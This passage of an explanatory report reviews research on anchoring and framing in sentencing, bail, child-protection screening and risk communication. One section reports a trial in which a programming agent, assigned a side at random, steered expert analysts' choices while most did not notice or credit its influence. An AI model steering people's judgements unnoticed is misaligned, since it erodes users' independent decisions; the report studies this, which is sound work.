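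Some of these tests were weaker than they look. In the first study, participants with a time limit were no more likely to say they had hurried than those without one, although they reported feeling more time pressure. In the second, everyone had to respond in the last two seconds, so the groups may have felt equally rushed. When other researchers asked people to write down every step of their reasoning, those people moved away from the anchor in one direction, in smaller and smaller steps. Röseler and colleagues reject the current version of the theory but still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising.

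*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, also supports adjustment over selective accessibility. Anchors influenced participants more when a second task divided their attention, as expected if adjusting away from an anchor takes effort. This finding may not be reliable either. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists two attempts to replicate older experiments on self-generated anchors. One failed, and the other had mixed results. It found robust anchoring, but the researchers advised caution about the conditions said to strengthen or weaken the effect, including mental load and advance warning.

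There is little evidence that judges would avoid an anchor's influence if they had a few more seconds or minutes per case. It is still unclear whether less distracted judges would do better.

### What moves judges' numbers

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, gave invented cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. They found four influences that the law gives judges no reason to follow:

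- Judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months than when they stated them in years.
- They awarded more compensation when they knew that the law capped such awards.
- They gave different sentences for the same crimes depending on the order in which they read the cases.
- A plaintiff's mention of an award seen on a television court show influenced the damages.

The months result is the most striking because nobody suggested a number. Thirty-six months and three years are the same sentence, but thirty-six presumably sounds like more, so a judge who thinks in months gives a shorter sentence. No reasonable inference about the case could justify the difference. The cap is more complicated. Legislatures use caps to hold awards down, but telling judges about one raised their awards. A cap is a legal fact about the case, but it only sets the most a court may award and gives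 no information about how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

Rachlinski and colleagues think that judges choosing a sentence construct the number on the spot from whatever is at hand. They use these results to argue against the common view that every case has a correct sentence, which judges measure with some error, much as an IQ test measures intelligence. On that view, judges would agree on sentences if they could overcome their prejudices and political differences. Rachlinski and colleagues compare sentencing with shopping: people always value a house above an iPad, but the exact price they would pay for either depends on their mood and on what they have just been looking at.

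In 1998, Kahneman and others proposed that jurors largely agree about how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how much punishment it deserves, but disagree widely about how many dollars that punishment should be. They attributed the disagreement to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no point that marks "severe". This could explain why anchoring is somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones, as Bystranowski and colleagues note in a passage quoted by Palo Alto University. Criminal law usually sets a minimum and a maximum sentence, which gives judges at least two fixed points.

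Unlike a criminal sentence, an estimate of risk can be checked against an outcome, because a released defendant either returns to court or does not. In principle, a judge could learn from these outcomes what a 30 percent risk looks like.

### Two demands at once

Most of these experiments gave participants a single anchor, but German judges hear two, usually the prosecution's first and then the defence's. Englich argued that speaking second puts the defence at a disadvantage, partly because defence lawyers' recommendations move towards the prosecutor's demand.

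Imhoff and Nickolaus, at the University of Mainz, tested whether the order of the two sentencing demands affects the sentence. They gave 475 law students the file of a man who had walked into a bar, seen his partner kissing another man, and killed him with a blow from a bottle. All parties agreed that it was manslaughter. The students read a police report, witness statements, the relevant law and the closing speeches, and then chose a prison term. Nobody asked them whether either demand was too high or too low.

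| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89.5 months | 87.9 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 102.9 months | 102.6 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 84.7 months | 85.8 months |

The order made no detectable difference, but both demands affected the sentences, and the defence had at least as much influence as the prosecution. Sentences rose by 13 to 15 months when the prosecution asked for 48 months more (an anchoring index of about 0.29), and by 17 to 18 months when the defence did (about 0.37).

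The spread of the sentences shows how this happened. In the first and third rows of the table, the two demands have the same midpoint, 90 months, and the average sentences are close. If every student had started from the midpoint, the sentences should also have been about equally scattered in both rows. They were much more scattered when the demands were far apart. With the prosecution first, the standard deviation was 31 months in the third row and 14 in the first. So some students appear to have stayed near the prosecution's figure and others near the defence's, a split that the averages don't show. A defendant's sentence would then depend on which kind of judge heard the case.

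Not all of this effect should be called bias. The demands came from lawyers who knew the case, and a student could reasonably treat them as professional opinions, as Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge. They probably deserved some weight, though nobody knows how much. The experiment kept the defence's demand fixed, so it can't show whether real defence lawyers ask for longer sentences after hearing the prosecutor. Bystranowski and colleagues, who pooled mostly civil cases, are less optimistic about counter-demands, concluding that they help to some extent but do not substantially weaken the main anchor.

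### How large the effect is on average

Anchoring studies measure effects in different units, such as months, dollars and kilometres, so a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, first converts each result to a common scale. One such scale is Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of answers within a group. Hedges' g is the same measure with a small correction for small samples. In Mainz, when the prosecution spoke first, the higher prosecution demand added about 13 months to the sentence, and the standard deviation was about 21 months, so g was about 0.63.

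Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 93 effect sizes and 8,549 participants. Compared with seeing no anchor, seeing one moved judgements by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). Groups given a high anchor differed from groups given a low one by 0.91 standard deviations (0.69 to 1.12), a larger gap partly because the two anchors can pull in opposite directions. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.91 means that someone who saw the high anchor will give a higher number than someone who saw the low anchor about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

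These figures may be somewhat too high. Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals favour studies that find an effect and researchers leave the others unpublished. Most of the studies they reviewed used students or members of the public as mock jurors, often with short written summaries in which a number stands out more than it would in a long trial.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers the whole field, with 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compare high anchors with low ones. The average effect was large (g = 0.825) and remained large after corrections for extensive publication bias. But an estimated 94 percent of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of anchor.

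### Random numbers and the dice study

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports reduced or null effects for random numbers, for numbers on a different kind of scale from the answer, and for incidental numbers, which people see in passing and never compare with their answer. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a 2021 post on the research-methods blog Replication Index, reached the same conclusion about incidental numbers. A docket number at the top of a file is an incidental number, so it probably has no effect on the sentence a judge gives.

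The finding about random numbers is harder to reconcile with the dice study. Other evidence also suggests that an anchor's relevance matters. In the experiment with 1,968 people, less informative anchors had weaker effects. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a 2015 study by Glöckner and Englich, who co-wrote the dice study, in which a relevant sentencing demand produced anchoring and a clearly irrelevant one did not. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary evidence that relevance matters in legal cases.

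There seems to be no published direct replication of the dice study. Anchoring in general replicates very well. When a large replication project repeated Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in 2014, the effects were two to three times as large as in the original study, but those questions did not involve dice or sentencing.

A "reduced or null" effect could still be small but real, and the dice study had features that might have enlarged it, such as the label "prosecutor's demand" and the instruction to evaluate the number. An arbitrary number can plausibly shift a sentence under favourable conditions, but there is much less reason to think the dice study is typical of what happens in court. The experiments that isolate bias most cleanly tend to find the weakest effects, while informative anchors such as a lawyer's demand have stronger effects that may be partly justified.

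### Experience and individual differences

Englich found no sign that experience protects judges from anchoring. In the German studies, experienced judges followed the anchor as much as junior lawyers did, and differed only in feeling more certain of their sentences. Most other evidence suggests that knowledge reduces anchoring at least a little. In the 1,968-person experiment, people who felt they knew more about a topic were less influenced by anchors. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, also found weaker effects with more knowledge. IWM, a German research institute, trains participants to different levels of expertise instead of comparing existing groups, and its first results show less anchoring among the experts. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary evidence that legal expertise makes a difference, but very few legal studies compare professionals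 and lay people directly.

These findings may be compatible. Knowing a lot about rivers narrows the range of lengths that seem possible, but knowing a lot about shoplifting cases may narrow the range of sentences much less, because judges disagree about the right one. When experienced German judges read the same shoplifting file, their decisions ranged from acquittal to fifteen months in prison.

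Courts would benefit from knowing which judges are most easily anchored, but no good test exists. Röseler, Weber and colleagues combined data from more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that most tests have very low reliability, meaning a person's score on one part of a test barely predicts their score on another. In one study using city distances, for example, the correlation between how far people adjusted on one question and how far they adjusted on the next averaged only 0.1.

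Individual susceptibility to anchoring is hard to measure, partly because nobody can observe what a person would have answered without the anchor. Someone who says 120 after seeing 150 may have been pulled up from 90, or may have thought 120 all along. Averaging over a large group cancels out such differences, but asking one person a handful of questions does not. People may also differ little in their susceptibility, which would leave little for a test to detect. Studies that link anchoring to intelligence or personality contradict each other, and Röseler, Weber and colleagues suspect that poor measurement is the reason. A court that gave its judges an anchoring test would learn very little about which of them are most susceptible.

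## Anchoring on algorithmic scores and on wrong recommendations

Researchers have altered risk scores in experiments and studied agencies' mistakes to find out how far people move towards a score and how much of its error ends up in their decisions.

### Lay predictions with and without COMPAS

Vaccaro and Waldo recruited 225 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. Participants judged 40 defendants drawn at random from a set of arrests in Broward County, Florida. A short profile gave each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. Of three groups of 75, the first saw only the profiles, the second also saw each defendant's COMPAS score, and the third saw the score with a written warning. Everyone earned a dollar, plus two more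 if they got over 65 percent of their predictions right.

Participants who saw only the profiles were right 54.2 percent of the time, and those who also saw the scores, without a warning, were right 51.0 percent of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.146). If the scores made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 15 percent of such experiments. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so the scores may have made people somewhat less accurate but are unlikely to have raised their accuracy by more than about one point. COMPAS alone was right 65.0 percent of the time, so participants did no better even when they saw the scores of a much more accurate predictor.

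The warning, which followed wording from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's Loomis decision, said that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk. People who saw it were right 53.5 percent of the time, not significantly different from the result for scores alone (p = 0.149). Nobody mentioned the warning when asked how they had used the scores. The warning did not indicate which scores were too high or by how much, so even a participant who took it seriously couldn't have used it to correct a particular prediction.

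Accuracy is a poor measure of the scores' influence, though. If a score leads someone to change ten predictions, five from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same. In their comments, some participants said they had ignored the scores. Others said they had relied on them heavily, used them as a starting point, or used them to confirm their own view.

### Scores shifted by three points

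Vaccaro and Waldo then altered the COMPAS scores and had new participants rate the same 40 defendants. One group saw each score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, with all scores kept between 0 and 10. The average rating was 3.88 in the low-score group and 5.96 in the high-score group, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

Vaccaro and Waldo describe the ratings in the low-score group as 42.3 percent lower than those in the high-score group. That figure is the gap of 2.08 points divided by 4.92, the midpoint of the two averages. Dividing by the high-score group's average, which is the usual method, gives 35 percent.

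Their anchoring index of 56.71 percent is also hard to interpret, because it can't be recalculated from the published averages. The two displayed scores were six points apart for a defendant with a real COMPAS score between 3 and 7. The gap was smaller near the ends of the scale, and was only three points for a defendant with a 10. If the gap had been six points for everyone, the index would be 2.08 / 6, or 35 percent. For the index to be 57 percent, the average gap would have to be about 3.7 points, which is possible only if at least a third of the defendants had a real score of 10.

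Vaccaro and Waldo averaged the index over the 40 defendants, and an average of separate ratios can differ from the ratio of two averages. But their figure for the loaded-dice study has a similar problem. They report an index of 67 percent, but the average sentences they quote (five months after a throw of three and eight months after a throw of nine) give 50 percent. They may calculate the index differently. The averages themselves support an index of at least 0.35.

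At least 35 percent of the error introduced into the scores therefore carried over into participants' ratings. The real scores predict far better than people like the participants do, so the best weight to put on a score is probably well above 0.35. Participants therefore probably relied on the scores too little, even though the altered scores shifted their ratings.

Scale distortion may also explain part of the gap, since the tampered scores were the participants' only examples of what a 4 or a 7 looks like. Every score in a group moved in the same direction, so the order of the defendants hardly changed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people notice when a particular score contradicts the file.

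Vaccaro and Waldo expected judges, bail officers and parole officers to respond much as their participants did. They relied partly on a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, who had people visit a house, read a booklet that included its asking price, and then estimate its value. The reported anchoring index was 0.41 for estate agents and 0.48 for business students, which suggests that professional experience gives limited protection against anchoring. However, valuing a house is very different from judging a defendant, and an asking price, like a risk score, is partly evidence.

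### Why another experiment found so little change

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, also studied lay predictions about defendants, with an apparently opposite result. Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw a machine's advice and could revise their answer. Participants changed only about 7 percent of their predictions after seeing the advice.

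Much of the contrast comes from what the experiments measured. Suppose a participant rates a defendant's risk at 4 out of 10, predicts reoffending only for ratings of 6 or more, and then sees a score of 8. With a weight on advice of 0.35, the rating rises to 5.4 and the prediction is still "no". The rating has moved about a third of the way to the score, but this shift doesn't appear in a count of changed predictions.

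The 7 percent is also a share of all predictions, including those where the advice matched the participant's own prediction. If, hypothetically, the two matched for 65 of 100 defendants, the advice could change only the other 35 predictions, and seven changes would be 20 percent of those.

The order of events also differed. People who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, but Vaccaro and Waldo's participants saw the score before giving any rating. Vaccaro and Waldo also compared groups whose scores were up to six points apart, so even a modest reliance on the score produced a large gap between the groups.

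A judge at a bail hearing makes a yes-or-no decision about release, like the participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, but may see the score before forming a view, like those in Vaccaro and Waldo's. A score could therefore shift the judge's impression of many defendants but change the outcome only in cases that were already close.

### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Real judges have also received wrong numbers by accident. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) found in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* that about 10 percent of the sentences recommended under Maryland's guidelines contained calculation errors. People had calculated these recommendations by hand from a formula, without software.

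The prosecutor and the defence lawyer usually prepared the worksheets. They looked up the seriousness of the offence in the statute and turned it into an offence score. For violent crimes, this meant converting a category into points and adding more for the nature of the crime. They then added up four elements of the defendant's record to get an offender score. The recommended range was printed where the two scores met on a grid, which had 120 cells for violent offences. Both lawyers were supposed to agree on the final form, but some forms still contained mistakes. One public defender told the researchers that the defence's copy, the last of six sheets of contact paper, was often hard to read.

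Bushway and colleagues recalculated the recommendations for 17,052 sentences that men aged 18 to 35 had received for a single offence between 2001 and 2004. Interns at the state's sentencing commission checked the original forms to exclude typing errors made after sentencing. The commission's executive director then reviewed 100 of the remaining cases and disagreed with the classification of 11.

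Calculation errors help separate the influence of a recommendation from the seriousness of the crime. Judges and guideline writers both think that serious crimes deserve long sentences, so sentences would rise with the recommendations even if no judge looked at the recommendations. Each additional month in the recommendation went with 12 to 20 additional days in the sentence, depending on the type of offence. An error changes the recommendation but not the crime, so any accompanying change in the sentence probably comes from the recommendation.

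When the recommendation was too low, it was typically too low by 18 months, and the sentence was nearly 8 months shorter. When it was too high, it was typically too high by 27 months, but the sentence was only 4 months longer. In drug cases, each mistaken month changed the sentence by 6 days, half of the 12 days that went with a recommended month in general. Property cases showed no effect. Converted to error pass-through, these effects can be compared with the laboratory result:

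| Setting | Error | Change in judgement | Error pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online ratings of altered COMPAS scores | scores up to 6 points apart | 2.08 points | at least 0.35 |
| Maryland, recommendation too low | 18 months | nearly 8 months | about 0.44 |
| Maryland, recommendation too high | 27 months | 4 months | about 0.15 |
| Maryland, drug cases | each wrong month | 6 days | about 0.20 |
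| Maryland, property cases | errors in either direction | none detected | about 0 |

The laboratory figure is within the range for Maryland, so experiments with online workers are not obviously misleading about the size of the effect. But a single average would hide most of what happened in court, because the same system passed on almost half of one kind of error and none of another.

Maryland's judges were free to depart from the recommended range, and state law didn't require them to explain why. Their sentences fell within the range less than half the time. When they followed a wrong range, they were relying on a form that was correct in about nine cases out of ten and that both lawyers were supposed to have approved. Relying on such a form is generally sensible, although this form also contained the scores needed to check the range.

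Bushway and colleagues think the recommendations had no effect in property cases because judges see so many of those cases. In general, sentences depended more on the recommendation, whether right or wrong, when the crime was rarer and the sentencing more complicated. Judges who weighed the recommendations sensibly would produce the same pattern, since a judge who has sentenced hundreds of burglars has little to learn from a grid. An experienced judge would also be more likely to notice a wrong range.

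It is less clear why errors towards leniency carried over so much more than errors towards severity. Each kind of error gave one side's lawyer a reason to object, so the lawyers' vigilance doesn't obviously explain the difference. In the Mainz experiment, law students also responded more to changes in the defence's demand than to changes in the prosecution's, but only slightly.

The figures may not reflect judges' decisions alone, because lawyers also use the worksheets in plea bargaining. A wrong recommendation could have affected the deal before the judge saw the case. An additional month in a sentence also did not always mean an additional month in prison. Bushway and colleagues found tentative evidence that parole boards reduced the effect of the errors on time served.

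### A fault in Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It later emerged that the database queries supplying the model with information during calls had sometimes returned zeros when the records contained other values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

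In this period the tool displayed a score from 1 to 20 even for the riskiest referrals. If the score for removal from home was 18 or more, it added a "mandatory screen-in" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The tool seems to have changed which families screeners sent for investigation, but not the overall share of referrals they sent, which stayed at about 45 percent. They sent 58 percent of the referrals that would have qualified for the label before the tool was introduced, and 71 percent afterwards.

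Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They sent 66 percent of all labelled referrals for investigation, but only 57 percent of those labelled by mistake. The difference was larger when scores were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and only about 30 percent of the others.

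The results of the investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among the investigated families in that range, investigators accepted more than half of the underrated ones for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Screeners could do this without knowing that the tool was faulty. They had the caller's account, and they could look up the family in the same administrative data that the tool used. If a query wrongly returned a zero for a family's past contact with child protection, the correct history was still in the county's records. The screeners had also learned to read those records before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff hired after its introduction would do as well.

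The tool did not help screeners find errors because it displayed the score without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs might have exposed the fault. It might also have made matters worse if screeners had trusted the summary and stopped consulting the original records.

This was not a randomized experiment, so families with a wrong score may have differed from other families in what the caller said. There is some sign of this among the referrals that deserved the label. Screeners were about as likely to send these families for investigation when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right. If a high score and its label had raised the rate from 58 to 71 percent, families who had neither should have had a lower rate. The families with wrong scores probably had something else in their referrals that caused concern, unless the tool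 changed how screeners worked in other ways, for instance by making them search the records more carefully.

The recalculated scores can also include later information, such as a change in who the records identify as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to such a change, the recalculated score would agree with the screener's decision partly because of that decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that this mattered less than the false zeros.

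These results cannot show exactly what share of the errors changed screeners' decisions, because nobody knows how many of the mislabelled families they would have investigated without the label. The direction of the errors mattered, as in Maryland, but the pattern was reversed. Screeners were mostly not misled by scores that were too low, yet more than half of the wrongly labelled families were still investigated. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override a label, but they could freely investigate a family with a low score.

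### Analysts working with an AI agent

The numbers in Maryland and Allegheny came without reasons, but an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, can give reasons for what it suggests. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, a randomized trial of how much such an agent sways the person using it. According to the paper, people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. The trial's participants were professional data analysts, not judges, caseworkers or other public officials.

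Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and finally recommended whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it. On the way they had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

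- measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- comparing farms by their adjusted levels or by their change over time
- covering all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- weighting farms by production or counting each one equally

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. Participants didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for its side, never distort the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

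On the four choices about method, participants picked the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report on the trial, puts agreement at 92 percent on how to measure productivity and 81 percent on which farms to cover, so the result did not depend on one unusually easy choice.

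In 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), so many participants probably had no opinion to change. In 39 percent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also influenced people who had already chosen a side. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 percent when it agreed.

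The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36 percent when it favoured ending the programme. In the main analysis, the effect was 17 percentage points and fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that a simpler analysis, without adjustments for participants' characteristics, was significant (p = 0.037), and that both tests looked for an effect in one direction only. By this stage, the analysts could check the agent's suggestion by comparing their own numerical results with a threshold.

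But the agent had already helped shape those results. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations from the options assigned to the agent alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

Participants rarely acknowledged this influence. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most of the junior lawyers who threw loaded dice also said the number was irrelevant to their sentences.

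KIberblick compares the result to anchoring because the agent usually spoke first. The comparison is loose, since the agent offered arguments and not just a number, and people may have found the arguments convincing. Following a good argument for a defensible option isn't a mistake. One planned test came closer to measuring error. It examined whether the agent could lead analysts to a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate of the programme's effect. The estimated increase in such recommendations was 23 points, but with so few participants it could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

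Working with the agent may have improved the analyses in other ways. Mediafax reports that three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors of method, compared with six of another 11 who chose to work without it. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused the difference.

The agent's influence may have been unusually strong in this trial because it was instructed to take a side and the analysts knew their methods but not farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years of experience or less. A caseworker who knows the local families, or a judge who has handled hundreds of similar cases, would have more knowledge to weigh against an agent's arguments. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

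Even when nobody assigned the agent a side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of test runs. Analysts who all use the same agent could therefore make the same choices, and their agreement would be weak evidence that other defensible choices lead to the same recommendation.

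## Framing: how the presentation of risk changes the decision

A tool's designer could describe the New Mexico defendants with the PSA's violence flag to a judge as "13 percent had a new violent case", "13 out of every 100 had one", or "87 percent had none". These versions contain the same information, so judges should respond to them in the same way. Adding the words "high risk" or a suggested condition of release also gives the judge someone's opinion about how much risk is too much, which the judge may have good reason to consider.

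### Percentages and frequencies

*Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) tested two wordings of the same risk on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who were judging whether a patient, Mr Jones, was dangerous. Some read that patients similar to him had a 20 percent chance of committing an act of violence. Others read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would commit one. According to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), 41 percent of the clinicians who read the second version refused to discharge him, compared with 21 percent of those who read the first.

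Slovic and colleagues think the frequencies called up more frightening images. "20 percent" describes Mr Jones abstractly, but "20 out of 100 patients" prompts the reader to picture 20 violent people. If so, other ways of making violence easier to picture should also make clinicians more cautious. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) tested this with 226 clinical psychologists in *Communicating Violence Risk*. According to Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, the psychologists who worked in forensic settings were less willing to release a patient after a vivid description of the violence than after a dull one.

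The experiment can't show which wording misleads people. Readers of "20 percent" may take the risk of violence too lightly, or readers of "20 out of 100" may take it too seriously. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to courts, because judges aren't clinicians and many never see either wording. Judges who see a COMPAS bar or a PSA score have to supply the percentage or the mental picture themselves.

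### Chance of harm or chance of no harm

Nicholas Scurich and Richard John tested positive and negative wordings of risk in civil commitment, the procedure by which a court confines someone it considers dangerous because of a mental disorder. People were more likely to choose commitment when they read that a person was 26 percent likely to be violent than when they read that the person was 74 percent likely to be nonviolent. Ruback and colleagues attribute the result to a strong aversion to losses. A simpler explanation is that the first wording makes people think about violence and the second about its absence.

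Framing also affects judges, at least when they give advice about money. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 American federal magistrate judges a set of short problems. In one, a copyright plaintiff had an even chance of winning $200,000 or nothing at trial, and a trial would cost each side $50,000 in legal fees. Some judges considered whether the plaintiff should accept $60,000 to settle, which was $10,000 more than the plaintiff could expect on average from a trial. The others considered whether the defendant should pay $140,000 to settle, which was $10,000 less than a trial would cost the defendant on average.

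About 40 percent of the judges advising the plaintiff favoured settling, compared with 25 percent of those advising the defendant. This is the usual pattern, in which people prefer a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss. The gap of 15 percentage points is much smaller than the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, but the two problems differ too much for a fair comparison. Because the judges were advising different parties, this also isn't quite one decision described in two ways. Scurich and John's wordings are closer to the choice a risk tool's designer has to make.

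### Labels and numbers

A label such as "high risk" saves the reviewer from interpreting a percentage, but people disagree about what such words mean. In *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues questioned 153 jurors from 14 commitment hearings after they had reached a verdict. Of these jurors, 81.7 percent thought that a 15 percent chance of reoffending made an offender "likely to reoffend", though few people would call a 15 percent chance of rain likely. The jurors may have meant that 15 percent was too high for a sexual offence, in which case "likely" expressed a judgement about acceptable risk as well as probability. They may also have chosen a low threshold to justify the verdict they had just given.

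Lay people seem to respond more readily to labels than to statistics. Jorge Varela and colleagues described a sex offender's score on the Static-99R, a widely used risk tool, in several ways to people reporting for jury duty. According to Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, the format changed how people perceived the risk, and a label had more influence than statistical results. A label could therefore help people tell a high score from a low one, but it could also exaggerate the risk. A 2019 experiment, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, found that a "medium risk" label on its own led jurors to severely overestimate the risk. However, the format did not change their choices about sentencing or release.

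Kentucky provides evidence about how labels affect real judges. From March 2011 to June 2013, court employees there answered the same 12 yes-or-no questions about each arrested person and added up the points, to a maximum of 24. A total of 0 to 5 was "low risk", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 or more "high". An employee then described the case to a judge by telephone, usually in a few minutes, and gave the label but not the total.

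Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reconstructed the risk-point totals from court records to compare defendants just below and just above a cut-off. After June 2011, being labelled "low" instead of "moderate" made a defendant near the cut-off 9.9 percentage points more likely to get bail without having to post money. Defendants with 5 and 6 points are almost equally risky, so the label had a large effect. The judges were not necessarily biased, because they couldn't see the totals and low-risk defendants really are safer on average than moderate-risk ones. The decision to hide the totals caused the unequal treatment of similar defendants.

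### How much detail to show

In 2013 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing tested formats for presenting risk on the people who would use its planned risk tool. Ruback and colleagues recruited 200 participants, including 24 judges, 87 prosecutors and public defenders, and 73 probation officers. Each participant read one-page summaries of six real cases and estimated the chance that the offender would be arrested within three years. They then saw a risk score, estimated the chance again and chose a sentence.

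Some participants saw only the total score. Others also saw the factors that had added points, and a third group saw all eight factors. Half of each group saw the rearrest rates for each score in a table and half saw them in a bar graph. The amount of detail made no detectable difference to the estimates. The choice of table or graph mattered only for the two burglaries, where participants who saw the graph gave slightly higher estimates in one case and slightly lower estimates in the other. With so many comparisons, those differences could easily be due to chance.

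The score itself had a clearer effect, though not in every case. The last column of this table divides the average change by the original distance from the rearrest rate, which gives a rough weight on advice:

| Case | Rearrest rate at this score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Share of distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% | none |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% | 0.15 |
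| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% | 0.39 |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% | none |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 0.21 |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% | 0.36 |

In all six cases, participants' first estimates were higher than the actual rate for people with that score. Where the score made a significant difference, it brought the estimates closer to that rate. But participants changed only 45 percent of their estimates. Some of this caution was reasonable, because the case summaries already contained the facts that went into the score. In the second drug case, though, the average estimate was still 24 points above the rearrest rate after participants had seen the score, and a one-page summary is unlikely to have justified so large a gap.

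The experiment is weaker evidence that format doesn't matter. Only about 33 people saw each of the six formats, so the study could have missed modest effects. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the score, as in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment. Every format gave the chance of an arrest, never the chance of no arrest, so the study doesn't test Scurich and John's result.

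Participants had clear preferences all the same. They wanted to see all eight factors, and ranked the graph above the table.

### When a score makes risk matter more

A score can also draw a judge's attention to risk and away from everything else the judge should consider. Under the law, judges are supposed to protect a defendant's liberty as well as prevent missed court dates and new crimes. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, investigated whether showing people a score changes how they balance these aims.

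This is difficult to test because people who detain more defendants after seeing scores may have become less tolerant of risk, or they may think the defendants are riskier. Asking each person for a risk estimate before the decision would distinguish the two, but it would also make everyone think about risk, including those who saw no score. Green and Chen therefore gave the two tasks to different people. They recruited 2,140 participants online and assigned about half to pretrial release and half to government loans for home improvements. In each setting, some participants saw scores and some did not. Within both groups, a quarter estimated risk for 40 people and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the "perceived risk" for the participants who made decisions.

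The scores were percentages in steps of ten, with no recommendation. They came from models about as accurate as real tools, with AUCs of 0.67 for defendants and 0.69 for borrowers. The scores made people's risk estimates more accurate in both settings.

In the pretrial setting, Green and Chen fitted these two equations, in which r is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points:

log-odds of detention without a score = −2.74 + 0.60r

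log-odds of detention with a score = −3.88 + 0.87r

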